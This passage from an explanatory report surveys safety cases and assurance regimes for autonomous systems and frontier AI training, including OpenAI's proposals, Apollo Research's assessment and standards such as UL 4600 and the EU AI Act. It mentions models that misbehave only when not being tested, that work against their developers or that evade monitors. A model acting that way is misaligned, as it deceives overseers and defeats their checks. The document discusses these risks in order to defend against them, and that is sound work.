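3. After a change or a persistent alert, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then replace the missing evidence, taking account of its cost and of how much each claim matters for safety.

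If a bank statement showed a repeat payment by the invoice agent, the company would have to re-examine its claim about double payments, but it wouldn't have to redo the proof about approvals.

One example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. It drives between four points, slows down if radiation reaches a warning level and stops if it becomes critical. One model checker examines the robot's control logic, and another, PRISM, calculates the probability of events such as a flat battery. When an engineer saves a change to the properties that PRISM checks, software runs PRISM again and rewrites that part of the case for relying on the robot.

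The example also contains a good illustration of a doubt that an automatic tool can miss. One claim is that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower Caution mode. The formula that PRISM checks is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)],

where F means "eventually", rad = 1 means that radiation is at the warning level and sw = 1 means that the robot is in Caution mode. This requires only that the two certainly coincide at some point. A robot that ignored nine warnings and responded to the tenth would satisfy it. (The other model checker separately checks that the right speed command follows each radiation reading.) The software would still put PRISM's answer into the case next to the claim, so somebody has to read the formula.

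Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the first phase so far. They still plan to add the monitors and a way to repair claims after a change, so the framework shows how evidence could fit together but not yet how well this works on a running system.

A simpler version already exists for ordinary programming. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (nikomatsakis, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent has to write down why it thinks the code meets each requirement and list the functions and tests it relied on. If anyone later changes one of them, an automatic check fails until an agent looks at the requirement again. The check ensures only that the reasoning refers to the current code, not that the reasoning is sound, though other agents can look for mistakes later.

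### Safety cases for training AI models

AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

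The proposed case has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well the sandbox contains it and how well monitors would detect trouble. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how people would then challenge it. Another team member writes a dissenting report on any holes in the argument, with a separate estimate of the risk, and the people responsible for the run have to reply. Senior leaders review the case, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. A newly discovered security flaw that might invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

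This has most of the parts of bounded trust, including grounds for withdrawal. The dissenting report is a sensible way to find doubts that the authors would rather not think about. The obvious weakness is that the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants the model.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal covers training with reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model. It does address agents that wait to misbehave until they are not being tested. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to stop a training run if that rate reaches a set level. Transcripts would be stored where nobody can edit them.

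By November, OpenAI was using safety cases itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes staged authority, in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. During research, the company is less sure of a model's intentions, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access.

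Evidence of this kind takes a lot of computing and time to produce. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing that OpenAI monitors, and that tighter security has significantly delayed its research.

Outsiders will test some of the claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. Six people from Apollo Research, one of the four, will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke this behavior, whether any model has tried it inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A model that behaves well only while the stakes are low might still pass the hard tests and have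 a clean record inside the company, so the evidence about training and detection matters most for such a model. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### What existing rules accept as evidence

Under UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, the developer's main piece of evidence is a safety case, which argues that the product is acceptably safe. Developers also have to get an independent assessment, but the standard doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark. They must choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that would show if a claim in the safety case proved false once the product was in use. For example, a carmaker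 might claim that its cars rarely brake hard for no reason, and then count how often they do.

Aviation has traditionally asked for evidence about the software itself. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels, and the strictest requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. This works for readable code but would reveal little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers rather than written conditions.

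ASTM F3269, an industry standard on runtime assurance for aircraft, lets engineers use a complex function that they can't fully verify if they apply the strictest checks to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function around it. The design is much like the Simplex architecture. Monitoring comes close to replacing a proof about the complex function, but only because engineers have shown that the parts around it work.

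The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems in addition to earlier checks. Providers will have to complete a conformity assessment before they put a system on the market. Article 72 then requires them to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies. They also have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but probably not an agent that pays a company's suppliers.

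Nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States have published joint principles for AI. As Abeywickrama and colleagues describe them, the amount of assurance should depend on both a system's autonomy and the consequences of failure, and the safety documents should change along with the system. Basing assurance on both factors is better than basing it on autonomy alone, because a robot near a reactor would be treated differently from an equally autonomous vacuum cleaner.

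Banks have less guidance. In April 2026, American banking regulators issued new guidance on managing model risk, but excluded generative AI and AI agents. Hsu and colleagues say that no published standard gives banks a testable way to state what an agent may do, how autonomously it may act, and what contains it. Vietnam's AI law goes further by classing AI in financial services as high-risk, and Tuan and Sanyal report that firms there have until September 2027 to comply.
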